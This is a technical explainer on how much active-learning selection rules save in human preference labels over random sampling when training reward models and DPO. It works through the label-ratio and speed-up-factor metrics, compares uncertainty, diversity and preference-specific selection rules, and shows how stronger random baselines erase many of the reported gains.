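# How Much Do Label-Efficient Alignment Methods Save over Random Sampling?

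## What does it mean to save labels over random sampling?

Label-efficient alignment methods train an AI system on human judgements while asking people for fewer of them. Alignment here means getting a system to behave as people want it to. For language models, the judgements are mostly comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. A training run can use tens of thousands of comparisons, and each takes someone's time, so researchers have proposed many ways of choosing which answers people should compare. The alternative is to choose at random, which takes no design work and is harder to beat than it sounds. A more sophisticated method is worth using only to the extent that it beats random choice.

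The idea of saving labels is older than language models. It belongs to active learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples people will label, usually in rounds. *A Survey of Deep Active Learning* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) notes that an effective algorithm can in theory make labelling exponentially more efficient. Whether anything like that happens in practice depends partly on how the saving is measured, and researchers have used several measures that can give very different results.

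### Comparisons as training data

In an influential early example from OpenAI, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write good short summaries of Reddit posts. They showed hired labellers a post with two candidate summaries and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for the quality of the response. They then used reinforcement learning to push the summarising model towards high-scoring responses. Their released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. Each is a preference pair (one prompt, two responses, a mark on the better one), and the mark is the "label" whose cost this report examines.

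A comparison contains no score, so the training method needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

This probability equals σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, so it depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts r to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one.

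The model rightly allows for disagreement. In a check on part of their data, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, and that the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model's accuracy in predicting such labels therefore levels off well short of 100%, however many labels it gets.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement-learning step, which maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before preference training. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model π* for that problem has a closed form, and solving it for the reward gives

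r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising constant that is expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model π itself:

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. For counting labels, the main difference between training a reward model and training with DPO is how researchers measure performance. They can score a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs held back from training. They often score a DPO-trained model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to a reference model's.

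### One round of active learning

Active learning begins with a pool of unlabelled examples. For preference data, these are prompts with pairs of responses that nobody has judged yet. The researcher picks a small seed set from the pool, usually at random, has people label it, and trains a first model. The researcher then uses a selection rule to score the remaining examples and pick a batch, such as those for which the model's predictions are least certain. People label the batch, and the researcher retrains the model on everything labelled so far. This repeats until the label budget runs out or the model reaches some target.

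In most published experiments no people sit in this loop. The researcher takes a dataset that already has labels, hides them, and reveals each one when the selection rule picks its example. This is cheap and repeatable, and it makes a proper control easy to run. (It also prices every label the same, which real annotators would dispute.)

The control is a random baseline, which uses the same training pipeline and label budget as the method being tested but chooses the examples to label uniformly at random from the same pool. If anything else differs, its effect can be mistaken for an effect of selection. *When does Active Learning Work?* (2014) argued that random selection should use exactly as much labelled data as the active method and be repeated many times, because scores vary a lot between random draws. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*,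 a review of 164 studies, call the random baseline "the single most important reference point". They add that its reported performance has differed by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. With differences that large, one unlucky random run can create an apparent gain for the method being tested.

### Two gaps between two curves

A learning curve plots performance against the number of labels used. The horizontal gap between the curves for a selection method and random sampling is the label saving, or how many fewer labels the method needs to reach the same performance. The vertical gap is instead the difference in performance at an equal number of labels.

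The number of labels a method saves depends on both its accuracy lead and how quickly accuracy rises with more random labels. Suppose that each doubling of randomly chosen labels adds d points of accuracy, and that a method leads random sampling by g points at the same budget. Random sampling then needs g/d more doublings to catch up, so the method reached that accuracy with 2^(−g/d) times as many labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that d was about 1.1 points for reward models trained on about 8,000 to 64,000 preference comparisons. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answers questions using a web browser, d was about 1.8 points.

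| Gain per doubling of random labels | Share of random's labels needed, with a 1-point lead | Same, with a 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 points (Stiennon and colleagues) | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 1.8 points (*WebGPT*) | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 15 points (an invented steep curve) | 0.95 | 0.87 |

On the summarisation curve, a one-point lead saves almost half the labels, though it would look small in a table of results. On the steep curve, a three-point lead saves 13% of them.

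Flat learning curves seem to be normal for preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a much larger reward model instead of human annotators. It then measured how much reward a language model could gain when the trained reward model picked among its responses. The gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons came by about 10,000. *WorldPM* (2025), which used about 15 million pairs built from StackExchange votes, found that training loss fell with the logarithm of the amount of data, but it found no clear trend on test sets with open-ended, subjective answers. When performance doesn't change with more labels, the number of labels a method saved can't be calculated.

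By the same arithmetic, a small error in measured accuracy becomes a large error in the estimated saving. If a reward model scores 70% on 1,000 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.45 points. On a curve that gains 1.1 points per doubling of labels, an error of that size changes the apparent saving by a factor of about 2.5. Scoring both models on the same pairs and averaging over several training runs reduces the error, sometimes substantially. Still, a claim that a method halved the labels needed on preference data may be only as strong as the evidence for a one-point difference in accuracy.

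### The label ratio

The horizontal gap is easiest to state as a ratio. Fix a performance level p, count the labels the method needs to reach it, and divide by the labels random sampling needs:

label ratio at p = x_method(p) / x_random(p)

A label ratio of 0.5 means the method needed half as many labels as random sampling, and a ratio above 1 means it needed more. Many papers report the inverse. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) defines "data efficiency" as the number of labels random sampling needs divided by the number the method needs. *STREAMLINE* (2023) calls the same quantity "labeling efficiency". A method that needs 100 labels where random sampling needs 200 has a labeling efficiency of 2×, or a label ratio of 0.5. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017) made an early measurement of this kind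 by counting the images of handwritten digits that each selection rule needed to bring the error down to 10% and then 5%. One rule needed fewer than half as many images as random sampling.

Theorists also define the saving horizontally, by the number of labels sufficient to reach a given error. *Activized Learning* (2011) warns that learning something can take far fewer labels than verifying that the model has learned it. An experimenter with a fully labelled dataset can check when a method hits its target at no extra cost, but a team that is buying labels has to pay for the ones it uses to check.

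The ratio depends on p, which someone has to choose. In *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), a study of models for designing the seals that guide car windows, active learning needed 15,000 labels to reach an R² (the share of variation a model accounts for) of 0.96, and random sampling needed 30,000, a ratio of 0.5. At an R² of 0.98, the ratio can't be calculated, because random sampling didn't reach that level within 100,000 labels. Random sampling did better on mean absolute error. Its best run had an error of 0.0503 with 60,000 labels, while active learning had an error of 0.0628 at its most efficient checkpoint, with about 76,000.

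Learning curves can also cross. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) describe one strategy that improves quickly and then stalls, and another that starts slowly but ends higher. They see no obvious way to decide which is better. On wildlife-camera images, *STREAMLINE*'s method was more efficient than its rivals at low accuracy, but less efficient over a range of higher accuracies.

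### One number for a whole curve

Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, propose to get rid of the choice of p by fitting a smooth function to each learning curve. One of the two functions they use is

p(x) = a∞(1 − exp(a₀ − x/b))

Here x is the number of labels added after the seed set, a∞ is the ceiling that performance approaches, and a₀ fixes the starting point. All methods in a comparison share those two values. Only b differs between methods, and it sets how many labels the climb takes. Since x appears only as x/b, a method's curve is the random curve squeezed along the label axis, and the label ratio is the same at every height:

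S = b_method / b_random

Kath and colleagues call S the speed-up factor, although a smaller value means a faster method. Their illustration sets a∞ = 0.9 and a₀ = −0.2, with b = 600 for random sampling and b = 150 for active learning, so S = 150/600 = 0.25. Working the two curves out at a few points gives this:

| Labels added | Random sampling | Active learning | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
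| 0 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.222 | 0.372 | 0.150 |
| 300 | 0.453 | 0.800 | 0.347 |
| 1,200 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.099 |
| 3,000 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.005 |

Active learning reaches 0.800 with 300 added labels, a quarter of the 1,200 that random sampling needs. The vertical gap, which is the difference in score at the same number of labels, grows from zero to 35 points and then shrinks to half a point. Reporting only the final comparison could therefore make active learning look superb or useless, depending on when the runs stop. The label count x also excludes the seed set. If both runs began with 200 labels, the totals at 0.800 would be 500 and 1,400, and the ratio of total labels would be 0.36.

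The older way to summarise a whole curve is the area under it. If the vertical axis is accuracy, this amounts to the average accuracy over all rounds up to the budget. *Learning active learning at the crossroads?* (2020) calls it the de facto standard in active learning but concedes that it is imperfect. Because the area averages the vertical gaps between curves, it also depends on where the experiment stops. For the two curves in the table, the average accuracy of active learning is 66% higher than that of random sampling if the experiment stops at 600 labels, and 7% higher if it runs to 6,000. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) addresses this by fixing the stopping rule beforehand. Its budget for each dataset ends when some method reaches 99% of the performance of full labelling, or when the best method has improved by less than 2% over the last fifth of the rounds. This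 makes methods within the benchmark comparable, but it does not convert the area into a number of labels.

The speed-up factor is measured in labels and rests on four assumptions: all methods start from the same performance, which a shared seed set ensures; all end at the same performance once the pool is empty; performance rises with every batch; and the label ratio stays roughly constant at every performance level. The fourth assumption matters most, but it cannot hold right to the end. When nearly the whole pool has labels, any two methods have labelled nearly the same examples, so the ratio has to return to 1. Between the start and that point, Kath and colleagues found the ratio fairly steady on audio, image, text and tabular data.

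They advise against computing S when a learning curve fluctuates a lot, or when the model has covered less than about 20 to 30% of the distance from its starting performance to its ceiling. They also warn about online settings, where no fixed ceiling exists. This warning probably applies to much language-model training, where the current model often generates the responses people compare (on-policy data), so the pool of responses changes as the model does.

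The assumption of equal ceilings may also be wrong. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2025), in *To Label or Not to Label*, fit a similar curve to image classifiers but give each method its own maximum accuracy. If the ceilings differ, no single label ratio describes the two methods, and no ratio exists for accuracies above the lower ceiling. Mussmann and Liang similarly note that, as the number of labels grows without limit, unequal final errors would drive the ratio to zero or infinity.

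The values that Kath and colleagues measured are far from 0.25. They tested six selection methods on four datasets in which an example can have several labels, using both the full data and 2,000-example subsets. With the exponential curve, 20 of the 46 fitted values were above 1, meaning that random sampling needed fewer labels. The lowest was 0.63, but the same case came out at 0.74 with their other, S-shaped curve. Some of the highest values are also unreliable. One method on an image dataset scored 2.62 with one curve and 1.78 with the other, in a run that ended far below the ceiling.

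### How often papers measure the saving

Kath and colleagues also reviewed papers from 2017 to 2024, mostly from six large AI conferences. Of the 449 that mentioned active learning in the title, abstract or keywords, 306 tested a selection method empirically, and 280 of those introduced a new one. Random sampling was among the baselines in 241 of the 306 papers. The other 65, about a fifth, had no random baseline.

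Of the 306 papers, 169 compared final performance at a fixed budget, which is the vertical gap at one point. Only 26, about one in twelve, reported the horizontal gap as a number by comparing the budgets needed to reach a fixed performance. Most papers therefore do not measure the saving that the field claims. However, 271 printed learning curves, from which a reader can estimate a rough label ratio when the lines are few and well apart, but not when seven methods overlap near the performance ceiling.

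Applied work often leads with a percentage of labels saved, but the comparison may be with labelling the entire pool. McEwen and colleagues point out that a large pool full of near-duplicates, such as millions of camera-trap photographs, inflates that figure, because a small random sample would also have been enough. In Kath and colleagues' illustrative curves, with a pool of 100,000 examples, active learning needs about 660 added labels to reach 99% of the ceiling, which is 99.3% fewer than labelling the whole pool. Random sampling needs about 2,640, which is still 97.4% fewer.

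McEwen and colleagues could average label reductions from only seven of the 164 biodiversity studies, all of which also reported a random baseline. The mean reduction was 64% and the highest was 89%. If all seven reductions are relative to random sampling, the mean corresponds to a label ratio of 0.36, far better than any result in Kath and colleagues' controlled tests. These seven studies are unlikely to be typical of the rest because they chose to publish such a figure.

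## How do these methods choose what to ask people?

Label-efficient methods differ mainly in their selection rules. Some rules date from the 1990s and treat a comparison like any other question with two possible answers. Others use features specific to preference data, such as the reward function implicit in a DPO-trained model. The rules can contradict each other. One popular rule selects the comparisons where the model predicts the largest difference between two responses, and another selects those where it predicts the smallest.

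Deciding what to ask involves choosing a prompt, choosing two responses to it, and deciding whether a person needs to answer at all. Papers often don't separate these decisions. In a ready-made dataset, each prompt usually comes with one stored pair of responses, so choosing the prompt also fixes the pair. When a model writes fresh responses, the pair has to be chosen separately, since ten responses to one prompt make 45 possible pairs. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) work on choosing pairs, and aim to label only the most informative ones.

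Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Deep Active Learning*, describe an approach that asks people to label the examples the model is least certain about and uses the model's own predictions as labels for those it is confident about. They warn that the model can end up repeatedly training on its own mistakes. The approach also makes the comparison with random sampling unfair unless the random baseline gets machine labels too.

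### Uncertainty about the answer

Let p be the model's probability that a person will prefer the first response. Three classic scores measure how unsure that prediction is:

least confidence = 1 − max(p, 1 − p)

margin = |p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The researcher picks the pairs with the highest least-confidence score, the smallest margin or the highest entropy. At p = 0.5, the least-confidence score is 0.5, the margin is 0 and the entropy is 1 bit. At p = 0.9, they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.47 bits.

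With only two possible answers, all three rules put the pool in the same order, because each depends only on how far p is from 0.5. An experiment that compares them on preference pairs therefore can't show which is better. The rules can rank pairs differently if annotators may also answer "tie". The margin rule would pick a prediction of 50%, 50% and 0% over one of 40%, 30% and 30%, because the gap between its top two answers is zero. The entropy rule would pick the second, which has 1.57 bits of entropy against 1 bit for the first.

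Since p depends only on the difference between two reward scores, uncertainty sampling on preference data means asking about the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest.

### Disagreement between models

A model may predict 0.5 because the two responses are equally good and people would split evenly between them, or because its training data included nothing like this pair. The first case is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or disagreement in the labels, and the second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. More labels can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so they are more useful on pairs where it is high, but a single value of p can't separate the two.

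An ensemble can. The researcher trains several models on the same labels, with different random starting points or different subsets of the data, and compares their predictions. (A cheaper version runs one network several times with random parts switched off.) Suppose five models judge two pairs:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Five predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 |
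| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.128 |
| Average entropy of the five | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.42 bits |

An entropy rule applied to the average can't tell these pairs apart. A variance rule picks pair B, and so does BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which scores a pair by

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

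The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even if any single model is assumed to be right. The difference is how much a label for this pair is expected to reveal about which model is right. It is zero for pair A, because all five models make the same prediction. It is higher for pair B, because most of the models are fairly confident and some of them must be wrong.

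This separation depends on the quality of the ensemble. Five barely trained reward models may all predict 0.5 for every pair because they have seen too little data, and the result looks the same as pair A. Agreement at 0.5 is evidence of a real tie only when the models have learned enough to be able to disagree.

### Coverage and diversity

These scores rate one comparison at a time, but people usually label in batches, and the fifty highest-scoring comparisons may be fifty versions of one question. Li and colleagues note that critics have faulted uncertainty methods for this, and that several later rules were designed to address it.

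BatchBALD computes the mutual information for a whole batch together. If a batch contains two copies of pair B, adding their BALD scores gives 0.85 bits. The joint calculation gives 0.65, because the first answer already reveals part of what the second would.

Coreset ignores predicted answers altogether. It represents each example as a vector f(x) of the network's internal features, and picks the unlabelled example that is furthest from its nearest labelled neighbour:

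next x = argmax over the pool of [ min over labelled s of ‖f(x) − f(s)‖ ]

Repeating this spreads labels over the whole pool, so that no example is far from a labelled one. It also tends to select outliers, which are by definition far from everything else, and pairs whose answer the model could already predict. The features of a deep network change as it trains, so the researcher has to recompute the distances in every round.

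Another way to seek the same spread is to cluster similar examples in the pool and draw from many clusters. Cluster-Margin also uses uncertainty. It first collects the examples with the smallest margins, then takes them from different clusters in turn.

BADGE is a neater hybrid, and it works with gradients, the changes that an example would make to the model's weights in training. The true label is unknown, so BADGE pretends that the model's own prediction is correct and computes the gradient that would follow. For a reward model whose last layer is a weight vector θ applied to a feature difference z, the gradient of that layer has length

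min(p, 1 − p) × ‖z‖

which is the least-confidence score times the length of the feature vector. BADGE then draws a batch one example at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest gradient already in the batch. Confident pairs all have gradients near zero, so they lie close together and BADGE seldom picks more than one of them. Near-duplicates also lie close together. One distance thus penalises both kinds of waste, with no setting to balance them.

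### Rules made for preference pairs

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, choose the prompt and the pair in separate steps. They draw a large random batch of prompts and rank them by the entropy of the language model's own responses, which they estimate from N sampled responses y₁ to y_N:

prompt entropy ≈ −(1/N) Σ log π(yₙ|x)

This is high when the model could plausibly answer in many different ways. (It also tends to be higher when answers are long, because the log-probability of a response adds up over its words.) They keep the top prompts, generate two responses to each, and rank the pairs by the difference in DPO's implicit reward:

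|r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|, where r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Muldrew and colleagues send annotators the pairs with the largest reward differences, the reverse of uncertainty sampling. Their argument is based on the DPO gradient, which weights each pair by σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)). At a reward difference of 3, this weight is 0.95 if the model ranks the pair wrongly and 0.05 if it ranks it correctly. Labelling such pairs should therefore find the model's confident mistakes and correct them with large updates.

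The argument depends on how often the model is wrong. A near-tie has a weight of about 0.5 whichever response wins. If q is the chance that the model has a pair backwards, the average weight at a difference of 3 is about 0.05 + 0.90q. This exceeds 0.5 only when q is more than a half, so near-ties have the larger average weight for any model that does better than chance. The rule could still work, because the weight is only one factor in the gradient, and a few large corrections may improve the model more than many middling ones. But the case for it weakens as the model improves, and Muldrew and colleagues base it on the early part of training. At the very start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the difference can't be used to rank pairs.

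Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, start from the same gradient but reach the opposite conclusion. Before anyone labels a pair, its gradient has two possible sizes, one for each answer the labeler could give. They score each pair by the expected size of its gradient divided by the standard deviation of that size. The score is based on the Sharpe ratio from finance, which divides an investment's expected return by its standard deviation. They include the standard deviation because a pair with one sensible response and one gibberish response would have a huge gradient if the labeler preferred the gibberish, but that won't happen.

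The sizes of the two possible gradients share a factor that cancels, so the score needs no gradient computation. Their formula for the version that treats both answers as equally likely, SHARP, is (1 + γ)/|1 − γ|, with γ = exp(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)). Substituting the Bradley-Terry probability p turns it into

SHARP = 1/|2p − 1|

This is one divided by the classic margin, so SHARP ranks pairs in the same order as margin sampling on the DPO model. A second version, W-SHARP, weights the two answers by the model's own probabilities. The same substitution gives 2√(p(1 − p))/|2p − 1|, which also falls steadily as p moves away from 0.5. Given the same model and pool, both versions should select the same pairs as margin sampling, a rule from the 1990s. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) also favour small margins in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*.

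The direction of a gradient carries information as well as its size. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, take the difference g between the gradients of the implicit reward for the two responses, and select the pair with the largest

‖g‖_{V⁻¹} = √(gᵀV⁻¹g), where V = Σ ggᵀ over the pairs already selected

V records the directions that earlier choices have covered. A gradient gets a higher score the less its direction has been covered. Lin and colleagues update V after each choice within a batch, so the batch doesn't fill up with duplicates. A language model has too many weights for V to fit in memory, so they compute gradients only for a small set of added weights and use a random projection to shrink them to, for example, 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to length one, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short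 responses.

The score is based on a theorem that bounds the error in an estimated reward difference. The theorem covers a very wide, fully connected network trained with an extra penalty term. Lin and colleagues argue that the conclusion extends to the transformers they train, but those differ considerably from the network in the theorem.

D-optimal design, from the statistics of planned experiments, uses a similar matrix with simpler ingredients. It assumes that the true reward difference for a pair is zᵀθ, where z is a fixed vector of features and θ is unknown. Each label narrows the range of plausible θ, and the rule picks pairs that shrink the volume of that range as fast as possible. This means maximising the determinant of

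H = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ

over the labelled pairs. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z, so the best next pair is the one with the largest p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z. The factor p(1 − p) falls only from 0.25 to 0.09 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes for a mild preference for close calls. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe the criterion as particularly popular for preference data, and credit Kveton and colleagues (2025) with adapting it to DPO.

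### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun think D-optimal design and related methods have the wrong goal. These methods reduce uncertainty about the size of a reward difference, but a preference depends only on its sign. Suppose the confidence interval for one pair's reward difference runs from 0.5 to 3.5, and the interval for another runs from −0.3 to 0.5. The first interval is almost four times as wide, but all of it is above zero, so that pair's first response wins wherever in the interval the true difference lies. The second interval includes zero, so either response could win. A rule based on width would choose the first pair, even though the answer can hardly matter.

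They put this into a design objective. Let λ be the share of the label budget that goes to each pair. G-optimal design, another standard criterion, chooses λ to make the widest interval as narrow as possible:

G-optimal: minimise over λ the maximum over z of ‖z‖_{A⁻¹}, with A = Σ λ_z zzᵀ

Zhao and Jun: minimise over λ the maximum over z of ‖z‖_{H⁻¹} / |zᵀθ*|, with H = Σ λ_z p_z(1 − p_z) zzᵀ

The main change is the division by |zᵀθ*|, the true reward difference, where θ* is the true parameter. A pair with a difference of 0.1 needs an interval ten times narrower than a pair with a difference of 1, so the design gives more labels to the comparisons that narrow it. Since θ* is unknown beforehand, the algorithm estimates it in rounds and drops pairs from its target list once their estimated difference is clearly nonzero.

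Their simpler, greedy rule takes the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated reward difference|

In the example, this gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for the wide interval and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the narrow one, so the method chooses the near-tie for labeling. The first term resembles what D-optimal design measures, and the second corresponds to uncertainty sampling.

A constructed example shows how much this could save. It has d pairs that share no features, and every true difference is 1 except for one near-tie at ε. Up to constants and logarithms, a rule based on width needs d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. The width rule spreads its labels almost evenly, as random sampling would, so the implied label ratio against random sampling is around 0.02. But in this example labelling one pair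 gives no information about the others, and preference learning is worth doing only because labels generalise.

The guarantee applies to the round-based algorithm. With high probability, its final model correctly predicts the preferred response for every pair in the pool, after a number of labels that depends on how close the two responses in each pair are in reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features, that people's choices follow the logistic model exactly, and that no pair is an exact tie. The last assumption is a serious one, because the algorithm would keep requesting labels for a tied pair forever. As with pair A, the uncertainty is aleatoric, so more labels don't reduce it. The proof also requires answers that didn't influence the choice of questions, so the algorithm ends by asking people the questions from all its main rounds a second time.

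Zhao and Jun tested a practical version of this algorithm only on synthetic data, with 100 pairs and budgets of 10,048 and 20,000 labels. That is at least 100 labels per pair on average, and no human labelling project works that way.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept a small language model frozen and trained only a linear reward score on its features, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random sampling and four other rules. They show its lead over random sampling only in a plot, and don't report the size of the lead or the ratio of labels the two methods needed for the same accuracy. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up with the greedy rule, and D-optimal design stalled after a good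 start.

In a second test, each trained reward model picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models graded the picks. On average, the greedy rule beat every baseline at three label budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

### Predicting preferences or improving the model

Asking people about near-ties suits someone who wants to predict which response people will prefer in every pair. It is less useful for improving a language model's answers, because mistaking the winner of a near-tie barely lowers quality, and the order of two bad responses hardly matters if the model will never produce either. Zhao and Jun defend the aim of predicting every preference by arguing that a reward model should capture fine differences and not just pick a winner. They also acknowledge that how a reward model's accuracy affects the finished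 language model is an open question.

Rules from the study of dueling bandits are closer to the second aim. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses two options, finds out only which one won, and tries to settle on the best. Double Thompson sampling does this with an ensemble of reward models:

1. Pick one reward model from the ensemble at random and take the response it scores highest.
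2. Pick a reward model at random again and take its highest-scoring response, repeating the draw if the response is the same.
3. Ask a person to compare the two responses, and retrain the ensemble on the answer.

Each response in the comparison is the best according to some plausible reward model, so people compare only responses that could be the best. The rule stops selecting a response once no model in the ensemble ranks it first.

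Favouring promising responses can still lead to uninformative comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies algorithms that use optimism, which means treating uncertain responses as if they were as good as the data allow. In its example, one of three possible responses has a true reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. When it is uncertain how the two bad responses compare with the good one, an algorithm called VPO can favour both bad ones. Because VPO draws both sides of each comparison from the model it is training, people then keep comparing one bad response with the other, and their answers provide no information about the good one.

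Li and Yan prove that, in a problem with three responses, VPO has at least a 16% chance of staying well short of the best achievable result for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the same penalty coefficient as in DPO. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 comparisons. They propose taking one response from the current version of the model and the other from the previous version, so that each comparison addresses the uncertainty that made the new response attractive. With that change, the accumulated shortfall depends only polynomially on the quantities in the problem, whereas the earlier algorithms could need exponentially many rounds to approach the best result. The proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses.

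## Does the saving survive a well-trained random baseline?

A selection rule can look effective because the researchers trained their models badly, even when the rule and random sampling share one training recipe, as they normally do. A poor recipe leaves faults that well-chosen examples may happen to repair. For example, a network trained on each photograph in exactly the same form every time tends to memorise it, and a rule that picks an unusually varied set of photographs may reduce the problem. Flipping and cropping the photographs at random during training (data augmentation) will also reduce it, and needs no extra labels. Researchers who leave out augmentation may credit the rule with a saving in labels that augmentation could have provided with random sampling.

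Most of the evidence comes from image classification, and especially from two collections of tiny photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has as many in a hundred. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, took sets of CIFAR-10 images chosen by a selection rule called VAAL and used them to train a standard network, ResNet18, in four ways. (VAAL trains a separate network to tell labelled from unlabelled images, then picks those that look least like the labelled ones.) With 30% of the images labelled, the average accuracies over five runs were:

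| Training recipe | Random sampling | VAAL |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 77.3% | 79.6% |
| SGD | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Adam with regularisation | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| SGD with regularisation | 87.8% | 87.7% |

Adam and SGD are two procedures for adjusting a network's weights, and regularisation discourages memorising. With Adam alone, VAAL led by 2.3 points. Random sampling reached 80.8% when 40% of the images had labels, so it would have needed about 18,300 labels to match VAAL's result with 15,000, a label ratio of 0.82 and an apparent saving of 18%. But switching to SGD raised the random baseline by 6.8 points, and VAAL's lead disappeared.

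### Random baselines in different papers

Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, collected the random-baseline accuracies that other papers had reported and compared them with their own. All of these are for ResNet18 with ordinary supervised training:

| Dataset and number of labels | Lowest earlier random baseline | Random baseline of Lüth and colleagues |
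|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 45% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 76% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 27% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 20,000 | 49% | 70.2% |

Many of the earlier figures were read off graphs, but an error of a point or two is small compared with gaps of 14 to 27 points. A selection rule could beat the 45% baseline by 20 points and still do worse than random sampling with a better training recipe.

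Lüth and colleagues improved the training recipe simply by tuning the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the choice of augmentation once for each label budget, before active learning began. With 200 labels they reached 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which had taken 1,000 labels in an earlier paper, so they estimate that the tuning was worth about five times as many labels.

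That estimate leaves out the labels they used for tuning. They compared settings on a validation set of labelled images five times as large as the starting set. For the 200-label result, that adds 250 labels, so a fairer multiple is closer to two, unless the earlier paper also had uncounted validation labels. A smaller validation set might be enough. Munjal and colleagues used validation sets of 2%, 5% and 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images to choose which version of a network to keep, and found that the set's size had no clear effect on accuracy.

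### How better training shrinks the lead

Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues tested the effect of augmentation directly in *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (2019). They started with 5,000 labels and added 2,500 at a time up to 20,000. Their network had 1.5 million weights, and they averaged results over two or three runs. Their selection rules included entropy, ensemble disagreement, coreset, and "learning loss", which trains an extra module to predict how badly the network will do on each image.

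Without augmentation, every rule beat random sampling on CIFAR-10, and learning loss led by 3.2 points. With augmentation (flips, crops, blanked-out patches and automatically discovered distortions), all the methods became much more accurate and the selection rules finished within 0.4 points of each other. Based on figures that Lüth and colleagues read off Mittal and colleagues' graph, the random baseline rose by roughly 4.75 points per doubling of labels, so a 0.4-point gap is equivalent to about 6% of the labels. On CIFAR-100, learning loss led by 1.4 points without augmentation. With augmentation, the differences became insignificant, the ranking changed, and some rules did worse than random.

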